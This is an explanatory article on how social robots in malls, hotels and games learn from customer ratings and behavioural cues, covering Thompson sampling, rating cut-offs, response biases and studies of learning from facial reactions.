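# Customer ratings and behavioural cues as reward signals for social robots

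## How does a social robot learn from people's reactions?

A social robot is a machine with a physical body that interacts and communicates with people. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021), a survey of how such robots learn by trial and error, uses roughly this definition, which excludes factory arms and on-screen characters. The robots it covers give directions in shopping malls, tutor children, remind older people to take their medication and tell jokes.

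Programmers can write all of a social robot's behaviour in advance, but Akalin and Loutfi point out that hand-written rules take a lot of labour and that people's needs and preferences change over time. The alternative is to let the robot try different ways of behaving and shift towards the ones that go well. To do that, it needs some sign of how each encounter went, which usually comes from the people it meets. A customer might tap a score on a tablet, smile, say goodbye, or walk off halfway through a sentence. Somebody has to decide how to turn these reactions into numbers, and the robot then learns from the numbers alone.

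### Customers who walk up

Most research on how social robots learn from people's reactions comes from laboratories, where experimenters choose the participants and can step in if something goes wrong. Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) say in *What you reward is what you learn* that sustained deployments among walk-up users are scarce. They ran a guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days, during which it had more than 1,400 encounters.

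Walk-up customers get no briefing before they meet the robot. They vary in age, mood and purpose, and many of them treat a robot that is supposed to give directions as something to chat with. The crowd also changes from day to day. Song and colleagues collected most of their comparison data, in which the robot picked its behaviour at random, on holidays, and most of their other data on weekdays. They judged the two crowds too different for a fair comparison and moved the comparison to an appendix. In a laboratory, they could have assigned people to conditions at random.

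What a robot can learn also depends on whether it sees the same person more than once. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* describes a 2023 study of a robot barista in a university common room. Staff and postgraduates came back for more coffee, so the robot could suggest drinks from their past orders and ask each of them for feedback at every third visit. Akalin and Loutfi count this kind of adaptation, with a separate way of behaving for each user, among the main advantages of learning robots. A robot in a mall mostly can't adapt this way, because it meets a stranger for a minute or two and has to learn something that will help with the next stranger.

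### Reward, policy and exploration

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. After acting, the robot receives a number called the reward, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible over time. It chooses what to do using a rule called a policy. In general, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A simple robot's policy might just be "speak quickly and briefly 80% of the time".

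The reward alone determines how learning changes the robot's policy. If the reward is 1 whenever a customer says goodbye and 0 otherwise, the robot will learn whatever behaviour produces goodbyes. Whether customers found the shop they were looking for does not affect what the robot learns, unless those who found it say goodbye more often.

The robot also has to explore, which means sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best to find out how well they work. Without exploration, a robot whose first few customers happened to respond well to slow speech could go on speaking slowly forever. One common remedy is to pick an action at random in a fixed fraction of encounters, say one in ten, and the best-looking action in the rest. This works but is wasteful, because the robot keeps picking at random long after the evidence has become clear, and it tries a hopeless option as often as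 a promising one.

### The bandit problem and Thompson sampling

The simplest version of the learning problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates and must decide which lever to pull next. Each option is called an arm, and the gambler sees only the payout of the arm just pulled. In the mall study, the arms were six ways of speaking, each combining slow, normal or fast speech with concise or detailed answers.

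Thompson sampling is a method for choosing arms that goes back to a 1933 proposal by the statistician William Thompson. When the reward is a plain yes or no, the robot keeps two numbers for each arm, *a* and *b*. Together they define a Beta distribution, a curve over all success rates from 0 to 1 that is high where a rate is plausible and low where it is not. Beta(1, 1) is flat, so every success rate is equally plausible. The average of Beta(*a*, *b*) is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the curve narrows as the numbers grow. Each encounter then goes like this:

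1. For every arm, draw one success rate at random from that arm's Beta distribution.
2. Play the arm with the highest draw.
3. If the encounter succeeds, add 1 to that arm's *a*. If it fails, add 1 to its *b*.
4. Leave the other arms as they were.

In an invented example, two arms both start at Beta(1, 1). The robot tries fast, concise speech with five customers and succeeds with four, which moves that arm to Beta(5, 2), with an average of 5/7, or about 0.71. It tries slow, detailed speech with another five and fails with all of them, which moves that arm to Beta(1, 6), with an average of 1/7, or about 0.14.

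The robot now chooses slow speech only when the draw for slow speech beats the draw for fast speech. A draw from Beta(1, 6) exceeds a given value *y* with probability (1 − *y*)⁶. If the draw for fast speech equals its average of 0.71, that probability is about 1 in 1,800. The draw for fast speech is sometimes much lower, though, and averaging over all its possible values gives a probability of exactly 1 in 132 that the next customer will hear slow speech. With more than two arms, the probability would be at most that, since slow speech would have to beat the others too.

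Choosing an arm rarely after five straight failures is better than never choosing it again, because five failures are weak evidence. An arm that works half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of failing five times in a row. In the mall study, each of the six arms got five opening tries before Thompson sampling took over. If all six had a true success rate of one half, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one of them began with five straight failures. Thompson sampling allows such an arm to recover. If the slow arm is eventually chosen and succeeds, its distribution becomes Beta(2, 6), and its chance of selection against the same rival rises from 1 in 132 to about 1 in 40. Its chance also depends on the rival's record. Against an arm with two successes in five tries, the slow arm would have had a 1 in 11 chance even before that success.

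The method is attractive for a shop floor because the robot explores heavily while it knows little and less as evidence builds up, without anyone having to set a schedule. But the robot remembers little about its encounters. Beta(5, 2) is the same belief whether the four successes came from pensioners on a quiet Tuesday or from families on a packed Sunday. The method also gives old evidence the same weight as new. Song and colleagues mention a standard fix for this second problem, shrinking *a* and *b* slightly before each update so that early encounters gradually lose their influence, but they report their results without it.

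Bandits also assume that the robot's choice has no effect on the situation it will face next. That is fairly safe when each encounter is with a new stranger, but it is clearly false within a single conversation, which calls for full reinforcement learning. The robot then keeps track of a state, a description of the present situation, and its actions help determine the next state. Akalin and Loutfi describe a Pepper robot for shopping malls whose state had 12 features, including whether the visitor was engaged and how far away they stood. Its eight actions included greeting, chatting and giving directions. A greeting might earn no reward by itself and still be worthwhile, because it leads to a state in which directions are welcome. To capture this, the robot maximises a sum of present and future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later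 rewards count. This takes more data, because the robot must learn about each action in each state and work out which of several earlier actions led to a smile at the end. Human reactions often lag behind their causes, which makes this harder. The developers of the mall system trained it on simulated users first.

### Explicit and implicit reward

A robot that serves people can get its reward from two sources. An explicit reward comes from a judgement that the person gives deliberately, such as a satisfaction score. An implicit reward comes from behaviour that the person did not intend as a judgement. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, a robotics researcher, gives an example of each. A person can press a button marked "good job" or "bad job", or can put aside the object that the robot has just handed over, which suggests that it was the wrong object for that moment.

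A button press needs no interpretation, but Candon (2026), in *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, stresses that people seldom press buttons and that doing so distracts them from their own task. People react during an interaction without having to do anything extra, but someone then has to work out what their reactions mean.

So far this sounds tidy. The literature is much less so, and what people say out loud is where it comes apart. Akalin and Loutfi define explicit feedback as direct feedback through an interface, such as a rating, and implicit feedback as spontaneous behaviour and reactions, among which they include speech. One of the studies they classify had a Nao robot tell jokes, after each of which the listener gave a verdict from "very funny" to "not funny". That is about as deliberate a judgement as one could ask for, yet it sits in their table under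 implicit feedback, apparently because it arrived by voice. The same table lists as explicit a robot whose reward was a child's move from a bad mood to a good one, with the mood estimated from the child's face. (A human trainer also steered that robot through an interface, which may be the reason.)

*Learning Socially Appropriate Robo-waiter Behaviours through Real-time User Feedback*, a study with 21 participants, uses the terms the other way round, with the customer's verbal responses as the explicit reward and facial expression as the implicit one. Gunes and Churamani (2023) keep that usage when they look back on the experiment in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research*. It is also closer to the source from which Akalin and Loutfi say they took the two terms. In that source, *Implicit Human Computer Interaction Through Context*, Schmidt counts speech input as explicit,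 along with typed commands. He calls an interaction implicit when a person's action is not primarily aimed at the computer but the computer uses it anyway. His example is a rubbish bin that scans the barcodes of whatever people throw away and draws up a shopping list.

The disagreement persists because "implicit" has several meanings. Serim and Jacucci (2019), in *Explicating "Implicit Interaction"*, found no consensus on the term and identified five meanings, including that the user did not intend the effect, was not paying attention, or did not know that the system was using the input. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a criterion from machine learning. It treats feedback as explicit if the system can use the measurement as it stands and as implicit if the system must first translate it. By that standard, a thumbs-up to a camera is implicit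 even when the person clearly meant it as feedback. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) calls feedback explicit when people know that the system will take it as an assessment, and implicit when it comes from people who are doing their own task and may be unaware that anyone is using their behaviour.

For a robot that serves customers, the most useful way to classify a reward signal is by whether the person intended it as a judgement of the robot. From here on, a reward is explicit if they did and implicit if they did not. A tablet score or a spoken "not funny" is explicit. A laugh at the robot's joke is implicit, and so is an ordinary goodbye, since people say goodbye out of habit. A person can know that the robot uses a signal without intending it as a judgement. Serim and Jacucci discuss a person who walks into a room knowing that the lights will come on, but who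 did not go in to switch them on. Similarly, a customer may know that the robot counts smiles and still be smiling at their own child.

Asking whether the person meant to judge the robot is the preferable test because it shows what the reward's designer still has to justify. An intended judgement may be careless or too polite, but it is at least about the robot. If the person did not mean to judge, the designer needs some evidence that the behaviour is associated with satisfaction at all. The test's weakness is that nobody can see an intention. A customer may say "thank you" as a verdict or just out of politeness. In practice, intention has to be inferred from the set-up, above all from whether anyone asked the customer for an opinion.

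Whether a reward signal is explicit or implicit does not depend on who or what reads it. Software picked out the laughs and smiles in another joke-telling study that Akalin and Loutfi review. In the mall study, three of the researchers watched a live video feed and pressed "Success" or "Failure" according to whether the conversation had reached a farewell or a thank-you, and the robot received the majority vote. Although the researchers pressed the buttons deliberately, the reward was still implicit because the customer did not press them. A spoken verdict is explicit whether a microphone or a shop assistant records it. Better equipment could fix a reading error, such as a speech recogniser hearing "funny" when the customer said "not funny", but it could not establish that a customer who said goodbye was pleased with the robot.

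## What does a customer's rating tell the robot, and what does it leave out?

A customer who taps 6 out of 7 on a satisfaction survey has given an opinion of the robot. The robot doesn't have to infer that opinion from sensor data, and the customer can base it on things that no camera picks up, such as whether the directions made sense. This is the main argument for using ratings as a reward, and it is a strong one. But the robot only gets a rating if somebody asks for one and the customer answers, and both steps affect the number it learns from.

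### From the request to the number

In *How was your stay?*, Chung and Cakmak put rating questions on delivery robots at three hotels and monitored them for about four months in 2017. The robot, Relay, has a touchscreen and normally carries small items from the front desk to guests' rooms. At one hotel, it stood near the breakfast room and asked for a rating out of five stars in response to "How was your breakfast?", then asked "How is your stay?". At the other two, it asked guests to rate their stay out of five stars after a delivery, and emailed the staff whenever a guest gave fewer than three.

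These set-ups reach different people. The delivery robots got feedback only from guests who had ordered something to their room, while the breakfast robot got it from people going to breakfast or waiting for the nearby lift. Staff had chosen the breakfast robot's spot and hours carefully, and when Chung and Cakmak stayed into the afternoon, they saw almost nobody there. The robot collected an average of 43 answers each morning in just under four hours. Guests who saw someone else using it tended to come over and look.

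The hotels wanted answers during the stay, while they could still put things right for an unhappy guest. But if a guide robot asks for a rating straight away, customers rate the directions before they have followed them. Someone who gets clear, friendly but wrong directions may well give a 7. Asking later would fix this, but the customer would be gone by then.

The designer then has to turn the answer into a reward. One robot that Akalin and Loutfi describe has only two buttons, worth +1 and −1, so its answers need no conversion. With a longer scale, the designer can use the score itself or pick a cut-off and count everything at or above it as a success. The mall study used a cut-off because the version of Thompson sampling described earlier needs a yes or no. Song and colleagues set it at 6 out of 7 because scores in their previous field studies had been so positive that counting a 5 as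 a success would have made most encounters successes.

### What the cut-off hides

The choice between 5 and 6 can matter a lot. The table gives invented scores for three arms, with 100 customers each.

| Arm | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Success at 5 or more | Success at 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 25 | 80% | 60% |
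| C | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 40% |

With a cut-off of 5, A and B look identical, although B earned many more 6s and 7s. A cut-off of 6 reveals that difference but hides the one between A and C. Both then succeed 40% of the time, even though C received twice as many scores of 4 or below. A robot trained with the higher cut-off would not learn to prefer A to C. The lower cut-off is probably better for an operator who cares more about not annoying customers than about delighting them.

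Robots learn slowly from rare events, so it helps if successes and failures are roughly balanced. The two hotels with delivery robots collected 1,707 and 709 answers, of which only 2.7% and 2.4% were below three stars. If the busier hotel rewarded its robot for every score of three stars or more, and a new behaviour cut low scores from 2.7% to 1.35%, a conventional significance test would need about 1,700 answers for each behaviour to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Collecting them would take eight months at that hotel's rate. By comparison, telling a 60% success rate from a 50% one takes about 390 answers for each.

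The stricter cut-off helps the robot learn, but a customer who gave a 5 may still have been perfectly happy. The robot could avoid the cut-off by learning from average scores, which were highest for B (5.48), followed by A (5.18) and C (4.61). But averaging assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is equal to the step from 6 to 7, and nobody asked the customers whether they saw those steps as equal.

Another way to deal with the problem is to ask customers which of two behaviours they preferred. Akalin and Loutfi describe a method of this kind, the duelling bandit, which uses the preference as the reward. A generous customer and a stern one who prefer the same behaviour can then give the same answer, even if they would have rated it differently. But each customer has to experience both behaviours, which is a lot to ask of someone who only wants directions.

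### Are customers just being nice?

High scores may reflect good service rather than generous customers. Even if every customer adds a point out of kindness, the best option still has the highest average, at least until scores pile up at the top of the scale. Politeness that depends on who is asking is a greater danger. Few people criticise someone's work to their face, and customers might be just as reluctant to criticise a robot that asks them for a rating.

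In a classic 1999 study, Nass, Moon and Carney reported that people rated a computer they had worked with more highly when that computer asked for the rating than when another computer or a paper form did. The differences were larger than one standard deviation, but each group had only ten people. FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, from 2020, and records it as failed.

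In that attempt, a Pepper robot, secretly operated by a person in another room, chatted for about a minute and a half with each of 107 students. Then Pepper, a different robot or a tablet read out questions about how likeable Pepper was and how the conversation had gone. On a 5-point scale, the students rated Pepper's likeability 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked, and 3.09 when the tablet did. None of the differences from Pepper's own survey was statistically significant, for likeability or conversation quality.

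This is decent evidence against a huge effect. It doesn't rule out a modest one, because the margin of error includes an advantage for Pepper over the tablet of about 0.4 standard deviations. The students also gave their answers aloud in all three groups, so the comparison could not have detected any politeness towards the researchers, which would have raised every score alike.

People also differ in how they react to a robot. Schermerhorn, Scheutz and Crowell, in *Robot Social Presence and Gender*, found that men gave more socially desirable answers to a survey that a robot administered, while women gave fewer and tended to see the robot as more machine-like. If that pattern carried over to satisfaction scores, a change in who visits the mall could register as a change in the robot's performance.

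Customers may worry more about the staff than about the robot when they give a rating. The manager at the breakfast hotel told Chung and Cakmak about liking to watch guests use the robot and listen in on conversations around it. The robot also danced when a guest gave the stay five stars, so everyone nearby could tell what the score was. Guests who wanted to see the dance also had a reason to give five stars. Some people in Chung and Cakmak's online survey said they would be less likely to answer in a lobby, where staff might see their answers. To get honest scores, a robot should collect them where nobody else can see. It is unknown how much being watched raised the hotels' scores, because the researchers were not allowed to talk to guests.

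Low scores have problems too. Both hotels with email alerts said the alerts helped them catch two or three unhappy guests a month, but the robots recorded about eleven low scores a month at one hotel and about four at the other. Chung and Cakmak don't explain the difference. Staff may have been unable to reach some of the guests, or some of the low scores may have been entered by mistake.

### Customers who don't answer

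The hotels' robots counted answers but not the guests who ignored the question, so their response rates are unknown. The online survey gives some idea of which guests might be missing. Chung and Cakmak asked 60 people to imagine either a good or a bad hotel stay and rate how likely they would be to respond to four kinds of request, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 5 (extremely likely).

| Request | After a good stay | After a bad stay |
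|---|---|---|
| Email after leaving | 3.43 | 3.73 |
| Kiosk near the front desk | 2.77 | 3.73 |
| Robot near the front desk | 3.03 | 2.33 |
| Robot delivering a snack to the room | 3.63 | 3.13 |

People who imagined a bad stay were more willing than the others to complain to a kiosk and less willing to answer a robot. Some said that a hotel with money for a robot should have money for cleaners. If real guests behave like this, a robot will collect too much of its feedback from happy customers, and a kiosk too much from unhappy ones. But the 60 participants were only guessing what they would do. The reported significance tests don't help much, because they are meant for comparing two answers from the same person, and each participant read only one of the two stories.

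The reasons people gave for answering are probably more reliable than the averages. Most often, they wanted the hotel to know how their stay had gone. The next most common reason was convenience, and one person said they might as well answer if they were already dealing with the robot. Others mentioned curiosity, fun, or a feeling that the robot needed a reply. At a science museum, too, visitors were more likely to fill in a questionnaire when a robot asked than when a recorded voice did, and least likely when nobody asked.

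Missing answers can lead a robot to choose the wrong arm if the arm itself affects who answers. If unhappy customers are half as likely to answer as happy ones under every arm, all the measured success rates are too high, but the best arm still has the highest rate. In an invented example where the arm does affect who answers, slow speech satisfies 50 customers out of 100, and 40% of all customers answer, whether satisfied or not. That makes 20 good ratings and 20 bad ones, a success rate of 50%. Fast speech satisfies only 40 out of 100. Satisfied customers still answer 40% of the time, but the others are irritated enough that only 20% of them stay to answer. That makes 16 good ratings and 12 bad ones, a success rate of 57%. The robot will learn to choose fast speech, even though it satisfies fewer customers, because more of the dissatisfied ones leave without answering.

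The obvious fix is to count every missing answer as a failure. This works in the example, where slow speech then scores 20% and fast speech 16%. But it also penalises any arm that gets customers to their shop so quickly that they don't stop to use the tablet. The reward is also no longer purely explicit, because the robot now also learns from people walking away.

### Asking again, and asking better

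Chung and Cakmak measured a response rate in the kitchen at the head office of Savioke, the company that makes Relay. For three weeks, the robot asked employees to rate the company's meals, and the researchers used video to count how many people took a meal and how many of them rated it. They compared a plain version with no face, a version with a face, sounds and lights, and a version that drove around the room. The moving robot caught the attention of 92% of the people in the kitchen, compared with fewer than 58% for the others, but the response rates did not differ significantly. The choice of meal affected response rates more, and the rates fell over the three weeks, possibly because the novelty wore off. One employee complained by email that the robot had become "pushy" and had followed them out of the kitchen.

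These people made the robot, so hotel guests might tire of it faster or slower. Still, the decline is a reason not to ask regular customers for a rating every time, so the robot barista's practice of asking only at every third visit seems sensible. The decline matters less for a mall robot that mostly meets strangers.

In an experiment for her doctoral dissertation, Candon tested whether a robot can get more feedback by choosing what it says and when. Participants played six rounds of a game based on Space Invaders, each lasting about a minute and a half, alongside a small humanoid Nao robot. The player and the robot each steered a spaceship, and they shared a score. Participants could press the up arrow to tell the robot "good job" or the down arrow to tell it "bad job". Candon analysed data from 71 people, after excluding one who had pressed the keys continuously.

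In rounds three and four, the robot showed a new behaviour, flying over to help on the player's side of the screen. Once in each of these rounds, it also reminded the player to give feedback. Half the participants got the reminder before the robot first crossed over, and the other half got it afterwards. Candon also had some robots ask for feedback "so I am a better player" and others "so we are a better team", and each robot kept to "I" or "we" in everything else it said during the games. This gave four groups of about 18 people.

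The timing of a reminder clearly affected feedback, but only briefly. In the ten seconds after an early reminder, people gave feedback at 22 presses a minute, compared with 12 after a late one. They also responded sooner, after about 3 seconds instead of 6. Over whole games, the timing made no significant difference. Feedback also fell from about 20 presses a minute after the first reminder to 14 after the second.

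The early and late groups gave feedback at significantly different rates in the first two rounds, before anyone had heard a reminder. Candon adjusted for this using four other differences between participants, including how agreeable they were and how much feedback they had given in the tutorial, but she chose these after noticing the problem, so the exact sizes of the effects are less certain than they look. It is easier to believe that the early reminder prompted some feedback. In the ten seconds after it was due, people who heard it gave feedback at 22 presses a minute, compared with 7 for people who had not yet heard any reminder.

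The wording had no significant effect on how much feedback people gave, but it changed what they thought of the robot. Players liked the behaviour of the "we" robot more, rating it 5.96 on a 7-point scale, against 5.47 for the other robot. They also thought it more proficient and less annoying, although both robots used the same strategies. A shop robot that switched to "we" might gain a similar half-point. With a cut-off at 6, that could turn many failures into successes even if the robot's directions were no better.

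### Which part of the visit did the customer like?

A customer's rating at the end of an encounter covers the whole encounter. Suppose a robot greets a customer cheerfully, mishears the name of a shop, apologises and then gives good directions. The customer taps 5. The score doesn't show whether the mishearing lowered it from 7 or the apology raised it from 3.

The bandit in the mall study attributed the whole score to the way of speaking it had chosen, which is fairly reasonable. If mishearings happen equally often with every way of speaking, they average out over many customers and only slow the learning. If fast speech causes more mishearings, it should score somewhat lower because of them.

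Learning from ratings gets harder when the robot has to learn about several choices at once. Four choices with two options each make 16 versions of an encounter. If the effects of the choices add up, the robot can use every score to learn about all four, for example by comparing all the encounters with a joke to all those without one. But if the joke only works after a short greeting, the robot has to try the combinations, with far fewer customers for each.

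Feedback during the encounter helps narrow down what a person is responding to, because a button press comes within seconds of whatever prompted it, but the reason for the press can still be unclear. When Candon asked her participants why they had pressed the keys, 87% ticked that the robot was on the left of the screen, where it came to help, 70% ticked that it was on the right, and 30% ticked "randomly". Of all the presses, 83.5% were positive, and a few people said they had praised the robot when it was doing better than they were.

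One could ask the customer what was good or bad. A Savioke employee complained that the stars left no way to say anything more specific, and Chung and Cakmak recommend an optional way to say more. But longer surveys are less convenient, and convenience was one of the main reasons people gave for answering. Someone must also turn the comments into a reward, and the comments may not help much with that. At the science museum, visitors asked by a robot tended to write more about their feelings and less about their opinions.

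A single score can also stand for several people. Song and colleagues found that customers on their own gave lower ratings than groups did. Groups may have had more fun, or the person holding the tablet may have been reluctant to spoil things for the others, and the score doesn't show which. If a child gets to the tablet first and taps 7, the robot records a success for the whole family, even if the parents still don't know where the shop is.

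## How is behaviour turned into a reward?

Even when a customer walks past the tablet without leaving a rating, the robot can record what they said during the minute or two they spent with it, whether they looked at it or at their phone, whether they smiled, and when they left. This record has no score, so the designer has to supply one.

### What a robot can pick up

The easiest cues to collect come from the robot's log of the conversation: how long it lasted, how many turns each side took, and whether the customer said goodbye, cancelled a request or walked off. Measuring duration requires only a clock and a rule for when an encounter starts and stops. Detecting farewells requires either a speech recogniser that works in a noisy mall or, as in the mall study, human listeners. The robot barista in *Feeding the Coffee Habit* also counted its apologies, which averaged 1.1 per order and reached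 ten in the worst case.

Tracking a person's face requires a camera with a good view and software to analyse the video. OpenFace, a free toolkit used in several of the studies below, estimates head position, gaze direction and "action units", which are movements of particular facial muscles, such as raising the outer eyebrows or pulling down the corners of the mouth. Usable video can be hard to get. In an online study, Candon had to exclude 166 of the 360 people who took part using their own webcams, for reasons that included too little video.

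Emotion is harder to recognise from voices than from faces. In *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, Kingsford (2022) retrained several publicly available emotion recognisers and tested them on people who were not in the training data. The face model was right 69% of the time, and the voice models about a third of the time. He attributes this to small datasets of actors reading scripted lines in a laboratory. One dataset has 24 actors with North American accents, so a robot in a Japanese mall would probably do worse.

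A camera can also estimate where a customer is looking, and a depth sensor can measure how far away they are standing. These cues mostly indicate engagement, meaning how much a person attends to and takes part in the interaction. An engaged customer may still be dissatisfied, for example if they are leaning in and staring at the robot because its directions make no sense.

Physical corrections, such as taking an object back out of the robot's hand, are more specific. To learn from one, the robot needs a model of the task so that it knows what else the person could have done. Candon developed such a method for people making pizzas with a robot. The method treats each of the person's actions as roughly the best one given what they want. A guide robot gives customers little to correct by hand, although walking in the opposite direction from where it pointed is similar to a physical correction.

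Using brain signals as rewards is still laboratory work. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated robot arm on replayed brain recordings from 12 people who had watched a robot make errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (Kim, 2025) is a master's thesis on the same experiment.

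### From a smile to a new policy

Suppose a guide robot tells a joke and starts giving directions four seconds later, and the customer smiles 1.5 seconds after that. Before the robot can learn from the smile, its software has to detect it, attribute it to either the joke or the directions, and convert it into a number.

Detection errors slow learning even when they are random. Suppose one way of speaking pleases 60% of customers and another pleases 40%, and the detector judges four in five customers correctly, whether or not they are pleased. The measured success rates are then 56% and 44%. Because the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 12, the robot needs nearly three times as many customers to detect it reliably. The better way of speaking still scores higher, but only because the detector's error rates are the same for both.

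The robot also has to work out what the customer was smiling at. People take time to react, and sometimes they react before an event because they can see it coming. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed people watching a simulated taxi and found that reactions tended to start between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Nods and frowns typically started about 1.5 seconds after whatever prompted them. A rule based on these figures would attribute the smile in the example to the directions, which had begun 1.5 seconds earlier. The joke is a more likely cause, but the rule would exclude it because it came 5.5 seconds before the smile.

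A wider window would include the joke but also the directions, and the robot would have to divide the credit between them. A designer can avoid the problem by giving the whole encounter a single reward, as the mall study did. The designer can also space out the robot's actions so that their windows don't overlap, which produces clean data but makes the conversation very slow.

The reaction then has to become a number. The designer can write the rule by hand, for example +1 for a smile and −1 for a frown. This is quick, but it assumes the designer knows what a smile means, and smiles are one of the more ambiguous cues. The alternative is to learn the mapping from examples, which requires a set of reactions to events whose value is already known.

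Updating the policy is easier than mapping behaviour to a reward. If the mapping gives a 70% chance that the customer was pleased, a robot using Thompson sampling can randomly record a success with 70% probability and a failure otherwise, then update the arm with that result.

### Learning what faces mean: the EMPATHIC study

Cui and colleagues wanted reactions to events of known value, so they paid people according to how well a taxi did in a game called Robotaxi. Seventeen participants, mostly computer science students, each watched three episodes. The taxi drove around an 8-by-8 grid, earning $6 for each passenger it picked up and losing $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. Participants started with $12 in poker chips, paid $4 to lease a taxi for each episode, and exchanged whatever they had left for a gift card. To make participants care about the taxi, the researchers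 let them choose which one to lease, but the choice affected only its appearance.

The researchers designed the taxi to drive badly. After each pickup or crash, it chose at random whether to head for passengers, roadblocks or parked cars. It also had a 10% chance of choosing again at every step, so it sometimes changed course just before reaching something. Participants knew that the researchers were recording their reactions "for research purposes", but nobody asked them to teach the taxi or to be expressive. In earlier studies of learning from faces, experimenters had told people to teach with their expressions.

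Before training any software, Cui and colleagues checked whether they could read the faces themselves. Each of the six authors watched one recording of every participant next to a version of the game in which coloured blocks hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. They scored the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0.

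The six authors' average scores were 0.57, 0.29, 0.26, 0.22, 0.10 and −0.18. Their overall mean of 0.21 corresponds to putting 60% of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The best author got 78% right, the only statistically significant result after correcting for testing six people. So the faces contained information about the rewards, but most of the authors could extract little of it, even though they had designed the experiment.

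The researchers then trained a neural network to do the same job. For each event, the network received OpenFace's measurements of the participant's facial muscles and head movements over a short stretch of video, and it gave a probability for each possible reward (+6, −1 and −5). It received no information about the game, so that it could work on other tasks later. An automated search for the best settings selected a stretch that began at the event, so the network made no use of people's anticipation and had to wait a little before it could classify the event.

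A single reading of a face is weak evidence, so the system combines many. Three rewards can be assigned to three kinds of object in six ways, and the system starts by treating all six as equally likely. After each event, it multiplies each assignment's probability by the probability the network gave to the reward that assignment predicts, then rescales the six results to add up to 1.

In an invented example, the taxi hits a purple object, and from the participant's face the network assigns probabilities of 60% to +6, 25% to −1 and 15% to −5. The taxi then hits a green object, and the probabilities for the same values are 10%, 30% and 60%. The assignment in which purple is worth +6 and green −5 scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, while the one with purple at +6 and green at −1 scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. After all six possible assignments are scored and the scores rescaled to sum to 1, the first has a probability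 of 46%, and there is a 70% chance that purple is the object to chase. The taxi can act on that belief immediately and revise it as more reactions come in.

Cui and colleagues tested the trained network in three ways. They first applied it to one episode from each participant that they had kept out of the training data. Its rankings were significantly better than guessing (p = 0.0024). When they retrained it without the gestures that two of the authors had marked by hand, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.021). In both cases, the network had trained on other recordings of the same people.

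The next test was live and used new people. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited ten friends and ran it in their own homes, without paying them or letting them practise the game. The taxi updated its beliefs from each friend's face while it drove. In seven of the ten sessions, it finished with the most probability on a belief that led to the right behaviour, which in this game is any belief that passengers are the most valuable object. Guessing would achieve that about a third of the time. According to the main text, nine of the ten taxis earned more than one driving at random, but in an appendix, nine had positive earnings and eight did significantly better than random. Both versions are encouraging, though the test was tiny and informal.

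The last test used the network with a physical robot arm that was meant to put cans in a recycling bin but sometimes picked up other things. Fourteen of the original participants had watched the arm. The network scored how positive their faces looked, and the average scores ranked eight of the arm's movements in roughly the right order (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). A robot in a mall could average reactions in the same way, because it can try each behaviour on hundreds of people and doesn't need to judge any one person's reaction accurately.

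The network had trouble telling a $1 loss from a $5 one. A strong initial belief that swapped the two was harder for the system to correct than any other starting point tested. Networks trained to judge every step the taxi took, including the many where nothing happened, learned nothing that carried over to new data. The paper suggests this was because neighbouring steps had nearly identical video but different correct answers. The method worked for clear events with gaps between them, which are uncommon in conversation.

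Unlike shoppers, the participants also had money at stake and nothing else to look at, which gave them reason to watch the robot closely. A shopper may be reacting to a friend, a phone or a shop window instead of the robot.

### Predicting which behaviour someone prefers

Candon studied people who were busy with a task of their own. In her online study, each participant played two games based on Space Invaders alongside a computer-controlled partner. The partner came over to help before it had shot all the enemies on its own side in one game, and only afterwards in the other. Of the 194 participants she kept in the analysis, 116 said they preferred the late help, 50 preferred the early help, and 28 had no preference.

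She trained four standard machine-learning methods to predict these answers, each time training on 193 people and testing on the one left out. She measured performance by the F1 score, averaged over the three answers. For each answer, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that answer that are correct with the share of people who gave that answer that the model correctly identifies. This is a stricter test than accuracy, since always predicting "late" would be right 60% of the time but would score only 0.25. Guessing at random scored 0.29, or 0.33 if the guesses matched the real proportions.

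| Information given to the model | Support vector machine | Random forest | Neural network | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Survey answers and nonverbal reactions | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Best result with added context | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The added context was information about the participant, such as personality and how often they played video games, or about the game, such as how many enemies each player destroyed. Adding more context did not always improve the score, and the highest score, 0.60, came from adding the game information alone.

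Reactions seem to have helped, but probably by less than the table shows. Each figure is the best that Candon got from several ways of preparing the data. She describes four ways of preparing the survey answers and 20 of preparing the reactions, so she may have tried 80 combinations. The best of 80 attempts tends to beat the best of four even if the reactions add no useful information. She doesn't report a significance test for the improvement or a check on a new group of people.

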